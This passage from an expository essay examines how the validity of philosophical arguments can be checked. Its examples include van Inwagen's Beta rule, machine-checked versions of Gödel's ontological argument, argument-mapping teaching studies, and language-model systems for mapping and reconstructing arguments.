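1. □(*p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*))) (a truth of logic)
2. N*p* (assumption)
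3. N*q* (assumption)
4. N(*p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*))) (from 1 by Alpha)
5. N(*q* → (*p* & *q*)) (from 2 and 4 by Beta)
6. N(*p* & *q*) (from 3 and 5 by Beta)

Suppose that Ann has a fair coin which she could toss but doesn't. Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads" and *q* be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true, because she doesn't toss the coin. Ann has no choice about *p*, since she can't make the coin land heads, and no choice about *q*, since she can't make it land tails. But she does have a choice about whether *p* and *q* are both true. If she tossed the coin, it would land heads or tails, and one of them would be false. So agglomeration is invalid. Since Alpha is hard to doubt, Beta must be invalid too.

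Beta also fails directly in an example by Erik Carlson, quoted in Gustafsson's *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (2017). Here *p* is still "the coin does not land heads", but *q* is "the coin is not tossed". The conditional *p* → *q* is false only if the coin is tossed and lands tails. Ann can't ensure that, and she can't ensure heads either, so N*p* and N(*p* → *q*) are both true. But N*q* is false, because she could toss the coin.

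An incompatibilist can't reject the coin example on the grounds that it presupposes compatibilism. It assumes that Ann can toss a coin but can't control how it lands, and both sides believe that about ordinary coins. Van Inwagen conceded in 2000 that Beta was invalid.

By then, seventeen years had passed since van Inwagen published the rule, although David Widerker had offered a counterexample in 1987. Meanwhile, the book seems to have changed minds. Van Inwagen likes to think it deserves much of the credit for making incompatibilism more common, and he remembers a colleague telling him in the early 1990s that incompatibilists had become the majority. This is only an anecdote, and readers may have been convinced by the informal argument without relying on Beta. Still, it suggests that an argument can influence experts even when one of its steps is invalid.

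### The repair and its price

The phrase "has a choice about whether *p*" hides an ambiguity, which Gustafsson makes explicit with two definitions:

- N-would *p*: *p* is true, and no one is or ever was able to act so that *p* would be false.
- N-might *p*: *p* is true, and no one is or ever was able to act so that *p* might be false.

Van Inwagen repaired his argument by adopting the second reading, N-might. If Ann tossed the coin, it might land heads, so she is able to act so that "the coin does not land heads" might be false. The counterexample fails because its premises are false on this reading.

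A rule can avoid one counterexample and still be invalid. Van Inwagen had once been nearly certain that Beta was valid, and having been wrong about it, he was much less confident that the new rule was valid. Hausmann thinks he should have been more confident, because the new rule can be proved. Suppose that N-might *p* and N-might (*p* → *q*) are both true, and consider any act that someone is able to perform. If they performed it, *p* and *p* → *q* would both still be true, and so would *q*, which follows from them. This holds for every such act, so N-might *q* is true.

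The proof relies mainly on a principle of the logic of "would" statements: if several claims would be true in some circumstance, then anything that follows from them would be true too. Some logicians reject the principle for impossible circumstances, but that doesn't affect Hausmann's proof, because an act someone is able to perform is possible.

Another repair keeps the old meaning of N but changes the rule to Beta 2, which lets one infer N*q* from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*). Pruss (2014) recommends accepting Beta 2 because it provably follows from a reasonable reading of N in terms of "would" statements, rather than because it is intuitive. But an argument that uses Beta 2 has to start from the premise N(*H* & *L*), that no one has a choice about the past and the laws taken together. Without agglomeration, this premise doesn't follow from N*H* and N*L*, so an incompatibilist has to defend it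 separately.

The N-might repair also makes the premises harder to defend. The premise about the laws is now that no one was ever able to act so that the laws *might* be false. On the Humean view, laws of nature only describe what happens and don't force anything to happen. Gustafsson points out that, if so, what the laws will turn out to be may still be open shortly after you act. So whatever you do, they might turn out to be different, and a Humean compatibilist can easily deny the stronger premise.

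Gustafsson's solution is to use the stronger reading only where the proof needs it. He proves two mixed rules:

- From N-might (*p* → *q*) and N-would *p*, infer N-would *q*.
- From N-would (*p* → *q*) and N-might *p*, infer N-would *q*.

With these rules, only one of the two premises needs the stronger reading. Gustafsson thinks the version with the weaker premise about the laws is especially compelling. To deny that premise while holding the past fixed, a compatibilist must say that someone was able to do something that would itself have broken a law of nature. So checking the steps closely improved the argument by reducing what its premises have to claim.

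David Lewis had already suggested in 1981 how a compatibilist might answer. If determinism is true, then had Ann raised her hand, either the past or the laws would have been different. Being able to raise it therefore seems to give her an incredible power. Lewis distinguished the ability to do something such that, if she did it, the laws would have been different from the ability to do something that would *cause* the laws to be different. A compatibilist has to credit her only with the first. In Gustafsson's terms, this means denying N-would *L*. The Stanford Encyclopedia agrees that Lewis's distinction spares compatibilists any incredible claims about causing things, but adds that incompatibilists can reasonably find even the first ability hard to believe in.

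The premise about the laws is therefore contested. Hausmann claims only that once both sides accept a few principles about "would" statements, they can stop worrying about validity and look for faults in the premises. He leaves open whether the premises are true. This is modest but definite progress in philosophy: an author acknowledged making an error, the corrected rule has a proof, and the disagreement between the two sides is stated more exactly.

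However, *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the coin refutes the original Beta only on a certain interpretation of "no choice about", and only if one rejects a disputed principle of logic called conditional excluded middle. On this principle, either "if Ann tossed the coin, it would land heads" or "if Ann tossed the coin, it would not land heads" is true. If the first is true, Ann is able to act so that the coin would land heads, even though she doesn't know it, and N-would *p* is false. If the second is true, the coin would land tails if she tossed it, and N-would *q* is false. Either way, one of the counterexample's premises is false. Robert Stalnaker's theory of "would" statements includes the principle and makes Beta valid, but Lewis's theory rejects the principle. Two competent graders could therefore give the same step opposite grades without disagreeing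 about free will.

One can always turn a dispute about a rule of inference into a dispute about a premise by adding the rule to the argument as a premise.

### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists without relying on observation. The logician Kurt Gödel wrote one down in 1970, and Dana Scott produced a variant of it. Both use the notion of a positive property, which Gödel left undefined except to say that he meant "positive" in a moral and aesthetic sense. Scott's axioms, in words, are:

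1. For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

A being is God-like if it has every positive property. A property is an essence of a thing if the thing has it and it necessarily implies every other property the thing has. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something.

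Logicians usually explain necessity with possible worlds. A claim is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from it, meaning every world that is possible relative to it. Systems of modal logic differ in the conditions they place on accessibility. K places none. In S4, every world is accessible from itself, and any world accessible from an accessible world is accessible too. S5 adds symmetry, so if one world is accessible from a second, the second is also accessible from the first.

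Suppose some positive property could not belong to anything. It would then imply every property, including its own negation, because nothing could have it and lack another property. Its negation would also be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. So every positive property could belong to something, and by axiom 3 there could be a God-like being.

Next, suppose a God-like being has some property. That property must be positive, because otherwise its negation would be positive and the being would have the negation. By axiom 4, the property is positive at every accessible world, so every God-like being in those worlds has it too. Being God-like therefore implies every property of a God-like being, so it is an essence of that being.

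A God-like being also has necessary existence, by axiom 5, so if one exists at a world, one exists at every world accessible from it. A God-like being is possible, so one exists at some world accessible from ours. Accessibility is symmetric, so our world is accessible from that world. A God-like being therefore exists at our world too, and exists necessarily.

Every step follows, as far as a careful reader can tell. Computer checks have confirmed this and also revealed several facts about the axioms that can't be found by reading the steps one by one.

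### Checking the axioms without judging whether they are true

Gödel's own version has inconsistent axioms. His 1970 definition of an essence left out the condition that the thing must have the property. A property that nothing could have, such as being a round square, then counts as an essence of everything, because it implies every property. Necessary existence requires that all of a thing's essences belong to something, and nothing can be a round square, so nothing could have necessary existence. But necessary existence is positive, and every positive property could belong to something. (Worlds from which no other world is accessible need separate treatment, and they lead to a contradiction too.)

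A computer-assisted study reported in 2016 that Gödel's axioms are inconsistent. Gödel may have left out a condition by mistake, since Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, notes that one of his earlier versions included it. Scott's variant also includes it. Checking only the steps would not have caught the problem, since Gödel's axioms validly imply both that God exists and that God does not.

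Scott's axioms are consistent if all five are true in at least one situation. They are all true in a single possible world, accessible from itself, that contains only a pebble, where a property counts as positive if the pebble has it. For any property, the pebble has either it or its negation, but not both. The pebble has every positive property, so it is God-like, and being God-like is therefore positive. Since there is only one world, whatever is positive is necessarily positive, and whatever exists exists necessarily.

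A consistency check can therefore rule out some sets of premises, but it does little to support the ones that pass. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, object to such tiny models on Gödel's behalf, since he believed that mathematical objects really exist. They added these objects to his theory and showed that it then requires uncountably many positive properties, which excludes every finite model.

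The most awkward consequence of Scott's axioms is modal collapse, which means that every truth is a necessary truth. Take any truth, such as that Ann did not raise her hand. A God-like being exists, and one of its properties is being such that Ann did not raise her hand. Being God-like implies all the properties of a God-like being, so at every accessible world, any God-like being has this property too. There is a God-like being at each of those worlds, so Ann doesn't raise her hand at any of them. If this necessity is the kind that rule Alpha applies to, it follows that no one has a choice about anything, even if determinism is not assumed.

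Someone who believes that Ann's hand might have gone up can't accept all the axioms, symmetry and the rules of the logic together. Modal collapse does not show which of them is wrong. But an opponent can show that the premises lead to this collapse without first agreeing with their defender about what "positive" means or whether God exists.

A similar argument concludes that an Evil-like being, which has every non-positive property, necessarily exists. It uses the same kind of proof as Scott's, but its axioms say of non-positive properties what Scott's say of positive ones. Both proofs would pass a check of their steps. Yet assumptions close to Gödel's original ones can be used to prove that no being has every non-positive property, so the conclusions differ entirely because of the choice of axioms.

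### Which axioms each conclusion needs

The results about contradiction, modal collapse and evil all appear in 30 files that Benzmüller and Scott wrote in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (October 2026), Benzmüller transferred all the files to a second proof assistant, Lean 4. A script compared 548 statements in the two versions, and they all matched.

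Benzmüller produced the Lean proofs with help from Anthropic's Claude, an AI coding assistant. He did not have to trust Claude, because Lean's core program checks every proof. Lean is therefore a reliable way to check the steps of arguments that someone has already written in symbols. DeepSeek could not find a similarly reliable way to check the steps of reasoning in general.

Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses. The lists for some of the main results follow, with the axioms numbered as above.

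| Result | Axioms used | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| Every positive property could belong to something | 1, 2 | none |
| Being God-like is the essence of any God-like being | 1, 4 | none |
| There is at most one God-like being | 1 | none |
| A God-like being necessarily exists | 1 to 5 | symmetry |
| Every truth is necessary | 1 to 5 | symmetry |

The table doesn't include the contradiction in Gödel's own version because his axioms differ slightly from Scott's. Deriving it uses only the axioms that correspond to Scott's 2 and 5 and the "not both" half of axiom 1. It needs no condition on accessibility, so switching to a weaker modal logic would not have removed the contradiction.

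The middle column shows the set *D*(*s*) for each result *s* if all five axioms count as contested. For example, a critic who rejects only axiom 5 can see that the first three results still follow.

Such a list shows what one proof used, which may be more than the result needs. Benzmüller's first Lean proof of the contradiction relied on the assumption that at least one individual exists, but only because an automatic simplification happened to use it. The earlier study had reported that proving God's possibility required symmetry, but Benzmüller later found a proof that did not. Showing that an assumption is indispensable requires a situation in which it fails, the other assumptions hold and the conclusion is false. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, found such situations for symmetry in both K and S4. In them, Scott's axioms are true but no God-like being necessarily exists. Lean has no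 model finder, so the Lean version records these results without repeating the searches.

Checking what a proof uses can also show that an axiom is stronger than its author intended. Instead of Scott's axiom 3, Gödel had an axiom that the conjunction of positive properties is positive, with a footnote extending it to "any number of summands". Read literally, "any number" includes zero, and everything satisfies an empty conjunction because it has no conditions to meet. If no God-like being existed at some world, everything there would also satisfy "there is no God-like being". Benzmüller shows that the axiom would then make this a positive property, and that a contradiction would follow from two of the other axioms. So a God-like being exists at every world, even in K and without axiom 5. He finds this argument too easy to be convincing.

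He therefore proposes that a conjunction must combine at least two different properties, as he thinks the footnote suggests. Under this reading, one of the two repaired versions of Gödel's argument makes a God-like being impossible, unless one also adjusts a definition. All of this concerned what the axiom implies and whether Gödel would have wanted those implications, not whether conjunctions of positive properties really are positive.

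Benzmüller also gave the theorems to six automated provers, which search for proofs without human help. Each problem included the axioms but none of the intermediate results. Together, the provers proved 232 of 294 theorems within a minute per problem. They proved none of the 35 statements for which the earlier study had found counterexamples, whereas the language models that grade steps have passed invalid ones.

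### When the logic itself is in dispute

Symmetry belongs to the modal logic in which Scott stated his five axioms, not to the axioms themselves. A philosopher who accepts all five but thinks S4 is the right logic of necessity can reject the conclusion, because it does not follow in S4. So the objection that troubled Beta applies here too. Grading a step as valid requires choosing a logic, and informed people disagree about the choice.

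Some of these choices are easy to overlook. Isabelle's usual logic is classical, which means every statement is either true or not true. Lean's built-in logic doesn't include this assumption, so Benzmüller had to switch on classical reasoning before the proofs would transfer. He also had to state separately that there is at least one possible world, which is automatic in Isabelle. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto worry that later users, including AI systems, will treat assumptions like these as neutral. For instance, some mathematical libraries stipulate that 1/0 = 0. This simplifies automatic proofs, but it also makes it a theorem that dividing by zero always gives the same existing object, which most philosophers of mathematics would reject.

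Their answer is a form of pluralism that lets a user inspect and change the logic. They define each logic of interest inside one powerful host logic by translating "necessarily *p*" into "*p* is true at every accessible world". The conditions on accessibility then become explicit assumptions, so a user can move an argument from S5 to S4 by changing a line. This is why symmetry can appear in Lean's lists next to the axioms about positive properties. A grader could report that a God-like being necessarily exists *if* axioms 1 to 5 are true and accessibility is symmetric, and a defender of S4 could accept that report.

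A monist would prefer one logic rich enough for every purpose. The most developed candidate is Edward Zalta's *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*, which distinguishes, for example, between having a property and encoding it. A fictional detective might be said to encode being a detective without being one. Benzmüller and colleagues respect the project but object that users must accept a large and distinctive set of commitments. Their own pluralist approach also has commitments, since its host logic is classical. Someone who rejects classical logic can use their tools to study a rival system, but must reason about that system classically.

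The translation into the host logic can also allow proofs that the original logic would not. In July 2026, Benzmüller gave a talk about questions the earlier study had left open and suggested that current AI systems might help settle them. Proofs settling the questions about S4 followed within a day, but he held them back because they seemed to rely on properties such as "being at world *w*", which the host logic can express and Gödel's modal language can't. Every step was valid in the host logic, but it was unclear whether the proofs belonged to the logic the argument was about. Benzmüller then found proofs that avoid such properties and showed that every result proved in the earlier study can also be proved without them.

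All of this depends on someone noticing the assumption. Van Inwagen had stated Beta as a named rule, so critics knew which step to challenge. The logical assumption behind the coin example was harder to notice. In 2020, *Choices, conditionals, and necessity* still called the example a decisive counterexample to Beta. Two years later, *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* argued that it depends on rejecting conditional excluded middle.

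## Argument maps and informal logic in a philosophy seminar

Few philosophers state their arguments as formally as Gödel did. Most write prose, so a reader has to find the steps before checking them. An argument map is a diagram that shows which claims support or attack which others, and it needs no logical symbols. After four weeks of exercises, first-year students in a seminar at Princeton were drawing maps of published philosophy from scratch.

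### How to build a map

A speech in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) is short enough to map in words. The character Cleanthes argues that nobody can do what Gödel later attempted, which is to demonstrate by reasoning alone that some being exists:

1. Something can be demonstrated only if its denial implies a contradiction.
2. Nothing that we can distinctly conceive implies a contradiction.
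3. Whatever we can conceive as existing, we can also conceive as not existing.
4. So no being's non-existence implies a contradiction.
5. So no being's existence can be demonstrated.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes the conventions that the Princeton students used. Each claim gets its own box, and the main conclusion, line 5, goes at the top. Below it, a green bracket labelled "because" holds lines 1 and 4. They share a bracket because they are co-premises, which means that neither supports line 5 without the other. For example, if there were some other way to demonstrate things, line 4 would not rule out demonstrating that a being exists. Lines 2 and 3 are also co-premises, and they share another bracket under line 4.

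Cleanthes could have added that every attempt to demonstrate a being's existence has so far contained a mistake. This would be a separate reason for line 5, with its own bracket, because it gives the conclusion some support whether or not lines 1 and 4 are true. The textbook chapter *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* points out that a map makes it easy to see that an objection to one reason leaves a separate reason standing. The graphs that researchers built for mathematical solutions could not record separate reasons, because each step had a single set of supports.

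Objections go under red brackets labelled "however". An opponent might attack line 2 with an unsolved problem in mathematics. We seem able to conceive that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and also that there is no such number, but one of these is impossible. An admirer of Gödel's proof might attack line 3 by saying that nobody who understands what a God-like being is can conceive of its not existing.

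Someone could also accept lines 2 and 3 but deny that line 4 follows from them. Line 2 is about what we can conceive *distinctly*, while line 3 is about what we can conceive at all. Perhaps we conceive of a being's non-existence only vaguely, and a clearer view would reveal a contradiction. This objection has to go on the bracket in the map, because it challenges the step rather than either line.

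In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) had a language model map this passage. Their system closed the gap by adding the unstated premise that whenever we can conceive of a being's non-existence, we conceive of it distinctly. With that line on the map, the objection about vagueness becomes an objection to a premise. Whether a grader reports a bad step or a contested premise therefore depends on who drew the map. A strict grader would also notice that line 3 covers only beings we can conceive as existing, while line 4 covers all beings, so the argument needs another premise.

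### The Princeton seminar

Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar in seven classes of 15. Over 12 weeks they mapped excerpts from works such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", Philippa Foot's "Killing and Letting Die" and the paper in which David Lewis answered the consequence argument. They worked in groups of two or three in class and spent another five and a half hours a week on problem sets, which they revised after the instructors commented on them. The instructors rarely explained the readings. Students commonly mapped co-premises as separate reasons, added premises the argument didn't need and left out important assumptions.

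Cullen and colleagues tested the students at the start and end of the semester with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. For most of these questions, a student has to work out what follows from a short passage or what would weaken its argument, and can do so without deciding whether the passage is true. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students. The researchers recruited mainly among those who had wanted a place in the seminar but had not got one.

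Students in the seminar answered an average of 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of the semester than at the start, while comparison students answered 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Part of this difference probably arose because the seminar group started with a lower average score, 15.9 compared with 17.4, and students with lower first scores tended to improve more. After adjusting for first scores, Cullen and colleagues estimated that the seminar raised scores by about 1.5 questions.

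They also had a grader, who knew neither the writers' identities nor the purpose of the study, score 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a large introductory philosophy course, who had done the same readings. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, but the confidence interval is wide (0.26 to 1.48) because there were so few essays. The largest difference was in how well the students understood the arguments. Seminar students averaged 7.5 on a nine-point scale, and the introductory students averaged 5.8.

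The university's enrolment rules prevented the researchers from assigning students to the seminar at random. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, reanalysed the data and found that the seminar students had lower scores on the SAT, a college admission test. Comparing students with similar backgrounds, they still estimated a benefit of 1.38 to 1.66 questions. But they calculated that an unmeasured trait could explain the result if it made a student 1.6 times as likely to take the seminar as an otherwise similar student. For instance, students who felt weak at logical reasoning may have been keener to enrol and also had more to gain.

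Even with random assignment, the study could not have shown what caused the improvement, because the comparison students had no intensive training in analysing arguments by any method. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the practice and feedback may account for some of the benefit, and that the diagrams may account for less of it than the study's title suggests.

Other research on mapping has similar weaknesses. *Charting the field* (2025) reviewed 45 studies in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, 26 had fewer than 50 participants, and only three were in philosophy. The reviewers found the measures of success too varied for definite conclusions. Crudele and Raffaghelli report in *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping* that Italian students improved, but the study had no comparison group. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*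 describes a better-designed trial with 81 psychology students, in which those who trained in mapping scored higher than a control group after eight weeks.

The size of the benefit also depends on the test. Cullen and colleagues cite research in which the same students took the LSAT questions and a popular critical thinking test, and the effects were a third as large on the LSAT questions. Eva van der Brugge, a co-author of the Princeton study, writes that most purpose-built critical thinking tests are technically poor and that an earlier mapping project in Melbourne had mixed results. She still thinks the case for mapping is clearer than for any other method of teaching critical thinking. Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, complains that outside researchers who tried the Melbourne method and got worse results had left out a crucial ingredient.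 He considers a great deal of practice the most important ingredient. If he is right, students may gain more from the practice than from the maps.

None of this is direct evidence that people can grade steps consistently. Cullen and colleagues did not report whether two instructors working separately would have drawn the same map of Thomson's paper. The essays do suggest that students who practise finding the steps understand an argument better, and a grader needs to understand an argument before grading its steps.

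### Steps that are not deductive

Many of the steps that the Princeton students mapped were not meant to be valid. Foot, for example, compares two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people passes someone who will die without help. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over a person trapped on the road. Foot expects readers to think the first permissible and the second wrong, and she uses such cases to support the general claim that killing is harder to justify than letting die. Both verdicts could be correct and the general claim still false, because the cases might differ in some other way that matters, or another pair of cases might count against the claim.

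Inference to the best explanation, which we use to conclude that other people are conscious, has the same feature, because there might be a better explanation that nobody has considered.

Adding premises can never make a valid argument invalid, but it can undermine any step that is not deductively valid. Pirozelli and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. Replying "the lawn isn't wet" disputes the premise, whereas "the sprinkler ran overnight" accepts the premise and attacks the step, which makes it what philosophers call an undercutter. How good the step was depends on how common sprinklers are, which is not stated in the premise, so a grader has to bring in beliefs from outside the argument.

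Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, has several substitutes for validity. One, from Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair's 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, is that good premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Suppose someone argues that fish can suffer because they learn to avoid places where they have been injured. Acceptability concerns the premise that fish learn this, while relevance and sufficiency concern the step from that premise to the conclusion. A sceptic and a believer in fish suffering could agree that the learning is relevant, since they would expect it from an animal that suffers. But they would carry their disagreement about fish into their judgement of whether the learning is sufficient, because the sceptic thinks an animal can learn this way without feeling anything.

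Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) helps to locate such a dispute. Toulmin called the general rule that licenses a step its warrant. In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda generally are British subjects. Toulmin called the relevant laws the warrant's backing, and an exception, such as having two foreign parents, would defeat the conclusion. In the argument about fish, the warrant is that animals that learn to avoid injury can generally suffer. A grader could mark this warrant as contested and report that the step holds for anyone who accepts it. Adding the warrant as a premise, without "generally", would make the argument valid but easier to attack.

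Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued dozens of common patterns of reasoning, which they called argumentation schemes, and attached a set of critical questions to each. The conclusion of an argument that follows a scheme is accepted provisionally, until someone raises a question that the arguer can't answer. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates the scheme for expert opinion with a Dr Smith who says that nobody needs sunscreen in May. The questions include whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree and what exactly Dr Smith said.

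### An argument from analogy

Thomson's paper contains one of the best-known analogies in philosophy. You wake up connected to a famous violinist. His admirers have kidnapped you because only your kidneys can keep him alive, and he will need them for nine months. Thomson expects readers to agree that you may disconnect yourself, although the violinist has a right to life and will die if you do.

On one reading, this is a counterexample to the principle that a right to life always outweighs a person's right to decide what happens to her body. If you may disconnect yourself, the principle is false, and that step is valid. To conclude that a pregnant woman may have an abortion takes an analogy, which fits Walton's scheme:

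- Pregnancy is similar to being connected to the violinist.
- You may withdraw the use of your body from the violinist.
- So a pregnant woman may withdraw the use of her body from the fetus.

The scheme comes with three critical questions. One is whether the claim about the original case is true, which here means whether you may disconnect yourself. Most readers say yes, but someone who thinks that saving a life is worth nine months in bed may say no. Because this question is about a premise, a check of the argument's steps would leave it open.

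Another question is whether differences between the cases weaken the analogy. A grader can list differences without holding any view about abortion. You were kidnapped, whereas most pregnancies follow voluntary sex. The violinist is a stranger, and the fetus is the woman's offspring. Disconnecting the violinist lets him die, while many methods of abortion kill the fetus. But saying that a difference *weakens* the analogy is a moral claim. The last difference matters only if killing is harder to justify than letting die, which Foot's cases are supposed to show. The grader could still report a conditional result that both sides could accept. For instance, if people owe help to those whose need they have knowingly risked causing, the analogy may cover pregnancy after rape but not most other pregnancies.

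The remaining question is whether the claim is false in another case that is also similar to the original. Thomson herself supplies one. She thinks that if the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, at no risk to your health, you ought to let him use them, although he would have no right to them. Anyone can describe this case without taking a side, but using it requires judging what you ought to do. A neutral grader can therefore collect differences and rival cases but cannot say how much they count against the argument.

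### Equivocation and begging the question

A common argument against abortion looks much easier to check than Thomson's:

1. It is wrong to kill innocent human beings.
2. A fetus is an innocent human being.
3. So it is wrong to kill a fetus.

In 1973, Mary Anne Warren pointed out that "human" here can mean either a member of our species (the biological sense) or a being with full moral rights (the moral sense). The grade a reader gives the step depends on how they combine the two senses.

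| Meaning in line 1 | Meaning in line 2 | Step | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| biological | biological | valid | line 1 is contested |
| moral | moral | valid | line 2 is contested |
| moral | biological | invalid | both are easy to accept |

The last row is a case of equivocation, a shift in a word's meaning like the one "suffer" could undergo in the argument about fish. The argument is tempting because each premise is plausible in the sense that suits it. A grader who only compared the words would pass the step. Replacing the ambiguous word with each of its definitions in turn and rechecking the step would expose the problem, without requiring an opinion about fetuses. However, a reader may suspect equivocation only after wondering why both premises seemed so obvious, which a grader told to ignore the premises would have no reason to do.

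The step is valid if the word has one meaning throughout, but Warren objected that one of the premises then begs the question. If the word is used in its moral sense, line 2 means that a fetus has full moral rights. Hardly anyone who doubts the conclusion would grant that, so the argument gives doubters no reason to change their minds.

A map can expose the crudest form of circular reasoning, in which a claim supports itself, because the arrows form a loop. But the mapmaker has to be willing to draw the loop. Pirozelli and colleagues designed their software to produce maps without loops because they held that a conclusion should not justify its own premises. If the software finds a loop while attaching leftover claims, it merges the claims in the loop into one, which would hide the circular reasoning from anyone checking the map.

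The fault in Warren's example is that people are unlikely to accept line 2 unless they already accept something close to line 3, even though the argument contains no loop. A grader can't find this fault by checking whether the premises already contain the conclusion, because that is true of every valid argument. The grader has to know why people believe the premise, and their reasons can vary. Someone who was taught that every fetus has full moral rights, but had never thought about abortion, might learn something from the argument. A list of contested premises would include line 2 but would not record that doubters have no independent reason to accept it.

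### Language models as mapmakers

Drawing argument maps by hand takes time, and several recent projects use language models to do it. Pirozelli and colleagues split the task into stages. A model first finds the claims, then the main conclusion, and then works backwards from the conclusion to find what supports or attacks each claim. Later stages separate co-premises from independent reasons, add implicit premises and identify undercutters.

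They tested the system on 42 arguments from a Brazilian textbook, some of them philosophical, averaging only 332 characters. It found the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases but could not handle conclusions that the text left implicit. When the system's map and the textbook's diagram shared at least two claims, about 81% of the links between claims matched. Two people also rated the maps from 1 to 3. The average scores were 2.86 for implicit premises, 2.85 for telling co-premises from separate reasons, and 2.90 for undercutters, which appeared in only eight of the arguments.

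These ratings are less impressive than they look, because the raters accepted interpretations that differed from the textbook's. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the maps varied considerably from one run to the next. Two maps of the same passage could both earn full marks but list different premises, and a grader would report different disputes depending on the map.

The system did much worse on student essays, which are longer, though still much shorter than a philosophy paper. Its score for finding links was below 1 out of 100, compared with 56 for an earlier system trained for such tasks. The test counted a claim only if its wording matched exactly, which explains part of the failure. But even when the researchers supplied the correct claims, the score rose only to 23. On short medical abstracts, the system scored 52 with the claims supplied. The earlier system scored 40, but it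 had to find the claims itself.

Some prompts discard information that a step check needs. *Graphionale* (2026), a study of how diagrams of a model's reasoning affect people's decisions, includes a prompt for turning text into a map. The prompt instructs the model to give every premise its own arrow to the conclusion and to draw arrows only for support. Lines 2 and 3 of Cleanthes' argument would then look like separate reasons, and the map would contain no objections.

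Toulmin's categories are another possible format. *GroundWork* (2026) cites work in which language models sorted arguments into claims, grounds, warrants and rebuttals without special training. It notes that documents often leave the warrants and rebuttals unstated, so a model has to supply them. It also favours letting users keep control of the reasoning while the model helps build the argument.

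Other researchers have asked models for critical questions instead of maps. Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from political debates, radio discussions and online forums, and about 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54), less closely than the students who graded legal reasoning. When 11 language models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about 57% of its questions judged useful. The true figure is probably higher, because the scoring missed some useful questions.

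Models often generate the wrong kind of question for checking steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly produced questions about the evidence for a claim, which test a premise. The researchers' earlier paper, *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), had found that models tended to produce questions about evidence, consequences and definitions, and that these differed from the questions in Walton's schemes. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes a system that combines the two approaches, and which won a competition on the same passages. Its prompts give a model the schemes that appear in a passage, along with their template questions, and then request the three best questions.

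Calvo Figueras and Agerri also tried using language models to judge the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Gemma 2, did fairly well when they only had to match a new question to one that people had already labelled. When these two and a third model had to judge directly whether a question was useful, their agreement with the human labels never exceeded a kappa of 0.1, which is close to chance. Changing the instructions, adding examples and further training barely helped.

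## Automatic reconstruction: making every argument valid

When a language model maps an argument, it can leave a gap between the premises and the conclusion that its users may not notice. A program can find the gap reliably once someone has written the argument in logical symbols. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two, called GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction). A language model rewrites a prose argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, adding the premises that the author left unstated. A program then tests whether the conclusion follows, and the model tries again if it doesn't.

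GAAR grew out of AAR (Automatic Argument Reconstruction), an engine for checking peer reviews. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) wanted to find criticisms that rest on false premises in reviews of AI conference papers. Human raters disagreed about criticisms that mixed true and false claims or took something false for granted, so the researchers used AAR to list each criticism's premises and had people rate them one by one. With one attempt, 89.5% of the model's reconstructions were valid, and people gave them an average of 2.9 out of 5 for faithfulness, or how well they kept the content and intent of the original. With feedback and up to ten attempts, all were valid and average faithfulness rose to 4.5.

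Listing the premises is especially useful in peer review because readers can often check a premise against the paper under review. If a reviewer assumes that the paper omits an experiment, anyone can read the paper to find out. No such document settles whether fish can suffer. When judging reviews, language models agreed with the human raters more closely about single premises than about whole criticisms, although the agreement was still only moderate.

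### The six stages of GAAR

AAR assumed that every argument was deductive and free of fallacies. When Ryu and colleagues tried it on political, social and legal arguments, it often distorted their structure by presenting inductive arguments as deductive ones. GAAR keeps AAR's cycle of translation, checking and feedback but has six stages:

1. *Fallacy detection.* A language model looks for fallacies. If it finds a formal one, such as "if it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing", the engine leaves the argument invalid and skips the logical check.
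2. *Reconstruction.* The model lists the premises and the conclusion. Its instructions describe either four general types of argument (deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation) or Walton's 60 schemes.
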